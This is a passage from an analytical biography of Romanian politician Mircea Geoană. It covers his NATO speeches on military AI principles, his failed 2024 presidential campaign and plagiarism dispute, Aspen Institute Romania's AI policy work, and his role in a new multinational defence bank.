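Geoană made much the same argument in many speeches, beginning with the importance of AI. In *Opening remarks by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană* (2021), delivered to the European Parliament's committee on AI that March, he called AI the most pervasive of the new technologies, especially in combination with big data, autonomy or biotechnology. He expected it to improve intelligence analysis by giving analysts more time to interpret data instead of searching for it, but this would depend on allies'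 willingness to share data.

Geoană told the committee that Russia and China were developing AI "with little regard for human rights and data privacy". He had warned in *Speech by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană on NATO and innovation* (2020) that the West might be on the verge of a new "Sputnik Moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. By late 2022 he was saying that Europe's technological edge was being seriously challenged for the first time in five centuries. He argued that the allies therefore had to move faster and work with private companies, which he estimated produced 90 percent of the technology used in defence.

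He was nonetheless confident that democracies would win, because people who can think and speak freely innovate better. He often added that he had lived almost half his life under communism and knew the alternative. But democracies also need their citizens' consent, and allied armies need to trust one another's systems, so NATO needed public principles for using AI.

Geoană also argued that NATO's standards carry influence abroad. At a July 2021 summit organised by the US National Security Commission on AI, he contrasted the EU's power to regulate with NATO's power to set standards, saying that a NATO standard on defence "almost automatically becomes the gold standard" (*Remarks by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană in the panel*, 2021). That September he told a Bulgarian conference that NATO would also set the standard for the ethical use of military AI.

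Geoană supported some of these steps better than others, and he gave little evidence about Chinese or Russian AI. He mentioned cyberattacks on hospitals during the pandemic to the European Parliament, but did not say that they involved AI or who was behind them. Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador in Washington, was more specific on the July panel, citing China's use of voice and facial recognition to repress people.

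The claim about open societies is also hard to reconcile with the warning about Sputnik. If freedom makes countries better at innovation, it is not obvious why authoritarian ones should be catching up. Geoană answered that democracies would stay ahead "if – and only if" they made more effort and worked together. This makes his two claims consistent, but it makes the first hard to test, since he could attribute any lost ground to a lack of effort. His experience of communist Romania is good evidence about a closed, centrally planned economy, but weaker evidence about China, which has large private technology companies.

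The analogy with NATO's other standards is the weakest step in the argument. Armies have a practical reason to adopt common standards for radios or ammunition, because their equipment will not work together otherwise, but an AI system that nobody can explain may still exchange data with an ally's system. NATO was also not the first to write such principles. Geoană acknowledged that it drew on the work of individual allies and of the OECD, an organisation of 38 market democracies whose AI principles dated from 2019. NATO's 30 governments agreed on a version for defence, which is worth having but does not show that countries outside the alliance will copy it.

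### Speed, restraint and voluntary rules

In Bucharest, Geoană argued that principles would create a predictable environment in which innovators felt comfortable working with armed forces. He did not think they would slow the allies down. He was probably right about some checks, since no army wants an unreliable system, and some engineers will work for the military only if it has clear rules. But validation and risk assessment take time. When an enemy already has a new weapon in the field, commanders may have to choose between finishing the tests and deploying a countermeasure, and Geoană's speeches give no guidance on how to choose.

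NATO has since put more weight on speed. In July 2024, while Geoană was still deputy, its annual report on new technologies called for a plan for rapid adoption. The plan that leaders endorsed in June 2025 aims to get new products into the armed forces within 24 months and encourages allies to accept risk. It retains some caution, as it also provides for NATO standards of approval. However, NATO's overview gives no deadline for the certification standard on responsible AI.

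Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, raised the other difficulty on the same panel in July 2021. Asked how to put AI standards into practice, he replied that "standards mean very little if they're not operationalised or implemented". The OECD could not force its members to comply either. It was building a catalogue of practical tools for developers, and it published national policies side by side so that governments would compete to do better. NATO would find it harder to publish such comparisons, because armies keep much of what they do with AI secret.

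The Review Board and the certification standard are NATO's reply to Cormann's point. They are sensible steps, but their effect depends on the allies. As Geoană told the data and AI conference in 2022, "we cannot tell nations what to do or not to do". Companies would need certification if defence ministries refused to buy uncertified systems, but each ministry would have to decide that for itself.

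NATO has more control over what it deploys itself, and funding can come with conditions. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Principal Adverse Impacts Statement 2025* (2026) refers to binding exclusion criteria that cover controversial weapons, and to a framework for responsible use. These conditions apply only to companies that take the fund's money. Otherwise, the principles are binding mainly where they repeat existing law. They may still have some effect, since an ally that ignored them would have to explain itself to the others.

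### The risks he discussed

In his speeches, Geoană warned mostly of dangers from other people, such as hostile states that use AI to undermine democracies, disinformation and cyberattacks, and rivals who steal technology or buy access to it. In 2020 he also mentioned data protection, the effects on jobs and the inequalities that biased AI tools can deepen. He often discussed public distrust of military AI. According to NATO's (2023) summary of a speech that November, he said that new technologies bring risks and need responsible development.

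Geoană said much less about how the allies' own AI might go wrong in war. In his speeches of 2020 to 2022, he did not discuss systems that mistake civilians for soldiers, operators who trust a machine too much, or how far a weapon should act without a human decision. He raised escalation once, quoting American guidance on the risk that competition could lead to conflict. The speeches were short and mostly meant to win over technology experts and officials. NATO's policy went further, with principles of reliability and governability that cover systems that fail or behave in unintended ways. Nuclear weapons do not appear in the speeches or the published summary of the 2021 strategy, although the magazine *NATO Review* carried an article in April 2024 on whether to ban AI from nuclear weapons systems.

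## The 2024 presidential campaign and his work since

Geoană resigned from NATO on 3 September 2024 to run for president a second time, this time as an independent. It was a natural time to leave, because he had been deputy for almost five years and Stoltenberg was about to hand over to Mark Rutte. In June, România Renaște (roughly "Romania Is Reborn"), an association that supported him, had publicly asked him to run. The PSD, which had expelled him twice, had its own candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu.

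Polls made Geoană look like a strong candidate. Several put him first in 2023, though the parties had not yet chosen their candidates. In July 2024 he led a survey on trust in politicians by the pollster INSCOP, with 33.4%, the business newspaper Bursa reported. That survey was not a measure of voting intention, since people can trust more than one politician.

Geoană ran mainly on his international experience. A commentator for the news site G4Media called him a talented diplomat and, for the moment, apparently the only reasonable option, but found his speeches "full of commonplaces and devoid of content". The commentator also accused him of unfairly campaigning in Romania while still a NATO official, and of using the alliance's image to make voters forget his years in party politics. Geoană resigned from NATO nearly twelve weeks before the vote, which ended the overlap, but the complaint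 concerned the months before that.

### Accusations from two rivals

On 29 October, in a debate on the television channel Antena 3 CNN, Elena Lasconi of the Save Romania Union accused Geoană of having met Tal Hanan, an Israeli who boasted of working on more than 30 elections. Undercover journalists had exposed Hanan in 2023 as a seller of hacking and online disinformation. Lasconi also published images, though these could show at most that the two men had met, not that Geoană had hired Hanan. Geoană denied the allegation and said it "smells of Petrov", apparently a reference to Băsescu, whom Romanian courts have linked to that code name in the files of the communist secret police.

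Ciolacu then said that a troll farm, an operation that runs fake accounts on social media, was working for Geoană from a residential building in Bucharest. He called for an investigation. Geoană accused him of abusing his office and asked him to disclose the address and his political source. He also asked whether Ciolacu had ordered someone to gather the information and, if so, whether he had done so as prime minister or as a candidate. The question was fair, since a prime minister can learn things from state agencies that he has no right to use against a rival, but it did not settle whether the troll farm existed.

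### The doctorate

Geoană received his doctorate from the Bucharest Academy of Economic Studies (ASE) in July 2005, after twelve years as a doctoral student. His thesis dealt with the North Atlantic area and Romania's integration into Euro-Atlantic structures. On 1 July 2024, while Geoană was still at NATO, the investigative journalist Emilia Șercan accused him of plagiarism in a PressOne article, *Mircea Geoană plagiarized from two American presidents*. She wrote that he had translated dozens of pages from the economic reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush sent to Congress, without quotation marks or attribution. She found copied material on at least 78 of the thesis's 279 pages, including text on 72 pages, 21 graphs and ten tables.

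Geoană replied that he had written the thesis "absolutely honestly" and within the rules of the time, and that any later change to the rules was a separate matter.

In August the academy's ethics committee confirmed plagiarism in only 43 lines and two tables. An anonymised annex published by ASE (2024) gives the reasoning. The 43 lines (325 words, or 0.36% of the thesis) came from the American report for 2003, which Geoană had not mentioned in the text or the bibliography. Other passages came from a work that he had listed in the bibliography, though not quite correctly. The committee considered it wrong to reuse a substantial part of another work and credit it only in the bibliography, but declined to call this plagiarism because there were no clear citation rules when he defended the thesis.

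PressOne objected in *Decizie* (2024) that 78 pages, about a fifth of the work by its estimate, had become 43 lines and two tables. Much of the difference arises because Șercan counted everything she found copied, whereas the committee counted only what it was willing to call plagiarism by the standards of 2005. Its decision therefore does not mean that Geoană wrote the rest of the disputed pages himself.

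His defence is only partly convincing. The rules may have been vague in 2005, but the committee found some plagiarism even by that lenient standard. The thesis also contains 36 citations, so he knew how to credit a source in the text. The committee's decision is the latest known ruling in the case.

It is hard to tell whether he lost votes because of the affair. The poll that ranked him first in trust came out on the same day as Șercan's article, too early to show any damage. Nicolae Ciucă, the National Liberal candidate, faced a similar accusation, and Times Higher Education describes academic fraud as common among leaders in the post-communist world.

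### Sixth place

Geoană came sixth in the first round on 24 November 2024, with 583,898 votes (6.32%). Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few had expected to do well, came first and Lasconi second. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election amid claims of Russian manipulation. The judges cited undeclared campaign funding and the unlawful use of digital technology, including AI.

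The annulment cancelled every candidate's result, but the objections concerned Georgescu's campaign, so the figures are still the best available measure of Geoană's support. He would have needed about three times as many votes to reach the runoff. He did not run when Romania repeated the election in May 2025. Ponta, who had taken the PSD leadership from him in 2010, ran but lost to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

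Sanda Nicola, a former journalist who worked on communications for the 2024 campaign, said in an interview two years later that Geoană's past in the PSD had "categorically" counted against him (Tudor 2026, *Sanda Nicola*). She said she had joined the campaign of a man who had left the party and made an international career, but many voters, especially in Bucharest and other cities, saw only the former party president who had had to manage the local barons. In her view, people did not find him acceptable and stopped listening, so his experience and arguments no longer mattered.

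Nicola also blamed the other candidates, who all attacked Geoană, though not necessarily in coordination. She called the attacks "character assassination" and said they drove donors and supporters away from a campaign that already had very little money. She also distrusted the polls, because the figures moved during the campaign in ways she could not explain, but the final result still astonished her.

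She knew the campaign from the inside, but she is not a neutral witness. She now heads a Bucharest branch of the National Liberals and has said that she could not have joined them while they were allied with the PSD, so blaming the PSD suits her current politics. It also doesn't explain why Geoană was leading in 2023, when voters already knew about his past. Her two explanations are more convincing together. While he was in Brussels he could seem separate from Romanian politics, and G4Media's commentator thought that younger people in particular believed he was different. Once he became a candidate, his rivals had good reason to remind voters of his record.

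The PSD had also brought him most of his votes. As its candidate in 2009, he won more than five times as many first-round votes as he did in 2024, and the party he later founded attracted very few. In 2024 the PSD's reputation still counted against him, but he no longer had its organisation or its loyal voters, who had Ciolacu to vote for. That would probably have hurt him even if nobody had mentioned Tal Hanan or the doctorate.

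### Aspen Institute Romania

After the election Geoană remained president of Aspen Institute Romania, which he founded in 2006 and has led since. The institute belongs to an international network of Aspen Institutes and describes itself as non-partisan. It brings together politicians, officials, business people and academics for seminars and policy workshops, and holds an annual forum in Bucharest with the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation. More than 2,000 people from over 40 countries have taken part in its programmes.

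Private companies support at least part of this work. *A Digital Future for All* (2025), a white paper from Aspen Institute Romania's technology programme, lists Vodafone, Google, the engineering company Enevo and the online retailer eMAG as the programme's partners for that year. The list does not show who funds the institute as a whole.

The white paper draws on workshops that the institute held with a parliamentary committee and the national cyber security agency, among others. The institute's main criticism of the Romanian state is that responsibility for digital policy is scattered among ministries. It wants a chief information officer with authority over all of them, and a national plan for the computing power and data that AI needs. Ministries would begin pilot projects with AI in public services by the end of 2026 and extend its use from 2027. Citizens would eventually get AI assistants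 to help them deal with public administration.

Some of the proposals would benefit the companies that support the programme. The institute recommends tax incentives for firms that adopt AI and reports a view from its discussions that regulation must "enable—not slow down—innovation". It also calls for clear procurement guidelines, privacy safeguards and a system for testing and certifying AI, all of which would make demands on suppliers. The paper gives much more detail on how to spread AI than on what an agency should do when a system makes a mistake about a citizen.

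Aspen Institute Romania returned to the subject in two seminars in the spring of 2026. The April seminar, held in Romanian near Bucharest, dealt with government and business. In the announcement, *AI, Competitiveness, and the New Architecture of Decision-Making*, the institute asked what happens to human judgment when AI changes how people produce and interpret information, and treated AI in critical infrastructure as a matter of national security.

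The second seminar took place in Brussels on 6–8 May, with NATO's support. Aspen Institute Romania's *Governing the Intelligent Alliance* gives its central question as how Europe and North America can govern AI to strengthen security and competitiveness "without undermining innovation or trust". Around 25 invited participants discussed set texts in private under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

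The question resembles Geoană's argument at NATO that the allies could have both speed and principles. But the texts are the institute's and do not quote him, and Tyson Barker and Radu Puchiu, not Geoană, moderated in Brussels. The texts show which subjects his institute considers important, but not what he now thinks about, say, autonomous weapons or NATO's six principles. His best-documented statements of 2026 are about the United States, Europe and the defence industry, and in these he speaks of military technology in general rather than AI.

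Newspapers in 2026 identified him by his institute and his former NATO post, and mentioned no current public office. It is unclear whether he wants one. In June he was the first guest on a talk show that the newspaper Libertatea produces with his institute. He said there that no defeat is ever final, and Libertatea used the remark as the headline of *Mircea Geoană, despre leadership, putere și România de mâine* (2026).

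### America, Europe and the Ankara summit

In February 2025 the American vice president, J. D. Vance, attacked the annulment of Romania's election in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. A year later Geoană welcomed the change of tone in Secretary of State Marco Rubio's speech at the same conference. The journalist Andreea Năstase (2026), in *Geoana*, quotes him calling Rubio's speech "balanced and encouraging" but just as clear that America was changing and Europe must too. The relationship remained "essential and unique", he wrote, but needed a new balance. He thought this especially delicate for Romania, which bases its national security on a predictable United States.

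He explained what he meant in an interview at the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, published as *Mircea Geoană, pentru Cotidianul, despre NATO 3.0, întâlnirea Trump-Zelenski și criza politică* (Crangasu, 2026). Rutte had spoken of a "NATO 3.0", which Geoană took to mean a Europe better able to protect itself and a renegotiation of which tasks fall to the Americans and which to the Europeans. He did not expect the summit to complete this work. He said Europe needed to know which American forces it could count on in an emergency, so that it could invest in the rest.

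He rejected the idea of fully replacing the United States, saying that it would cost too much and take too long, and that Europe lacked the technology. These are good arguments against replacing everything at once, but weaker ones against replacing particular American capabilities over ten or fifteen years, which is roughly what Europe could plan if it had the clarity he called for.

He was also sure that the United States had no interest in abandoning Europe, and he called the tensions between them superficial. That is harder to reconcile with the rest of the interview, because if Europeans do not know which American forces would come to their aid, the disagreement concerns the core of the alliance. Geoană may well have been speaking diplomatically, since a public warning from a former NATO deputy could make the American commitment look doubtful. The next day he told Digi24, a Romanian news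 channel, that the summit's final declaration would send a message of unity.

Geoană supported Romania's request for allied help after threats from Russia and expected the allies to grant it, partly because of the country's valuable economic assets in the Black Sea. But he said that Romania had neglected its army and defence industry for decades and must not miss the chance to rebuild them. He also wanted a government with full powers as soon as possible. Although he had once tried to win the presidency through an alliance of the PSD and the National Liberals, he argued that a long partnership between them was bad for democracy because it left only one other political force in opposition.

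### The defence bank

In a June 2026 Facebook post reported by Agerpres, Geoană said he had initiated the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank project while at NATO, as another source of finance alongside DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. He said he now sat on the board of the bank's Development Group with former NATO colleagues and specialists in finance, law and consulting. He added that years of work had gone into persuading governments that they needed such a bank.

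The bank is meant to lower the cost of borrowing for defence. Member states would provide its capital and back it. If it obtains the AAA credit rating it is seeking, it can borrow cheaply on the markets and pass the lower rates on to its borrowers. Geoană wants this to help small and medium-sized companies above all, and countries with tight budgets and high borrowing costs, such as Romania. The bank would fill a gap left by the two NATO programmes, neither of which offers the loans manufacturers usually need to expand a factory.

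Governments announced their commitment to the bank at the Ankara summit, and Canada convened negotiations in Montreal. Nine countries signed the founding agreement in Luxembourg on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *9 countries sign agreement to launch defense bank* (2026). They were Albania, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine. The bank will have its headquarters in Canada and a regional office in Romania. It aims to open in 2027, once its members ratify the agreement.

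The bank's authorised capital of €100 billion is the limit on the shares that members may take up, not money it already has. The United States, Germany, France and Britain are not among the founders. A top credit rating will be harder to win without the backing of large economies, so it matters whether more of them sign. *Global defense bank launched as other nations given extra time to join* (Withers, Jones and Papadimas, 2026) reports that other countries still have time to do so.

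In Romania, *România, printre țările fondatoare ale Băncii pentru Apărare, Securitate și Reziliență* (Ilie, 2026) called the bank a Canadian-led initiative. This does not contradict Geoană, who thanked the Canadian and Luxembourg prime ministers for their leadership. He may have promoted the idea at NATO and afterwards, and Canada may then have turned it into a treaty. But the claim that he initiated it rests on his own account, and he shares the credit for the later campaign with the rest of the Development Group.
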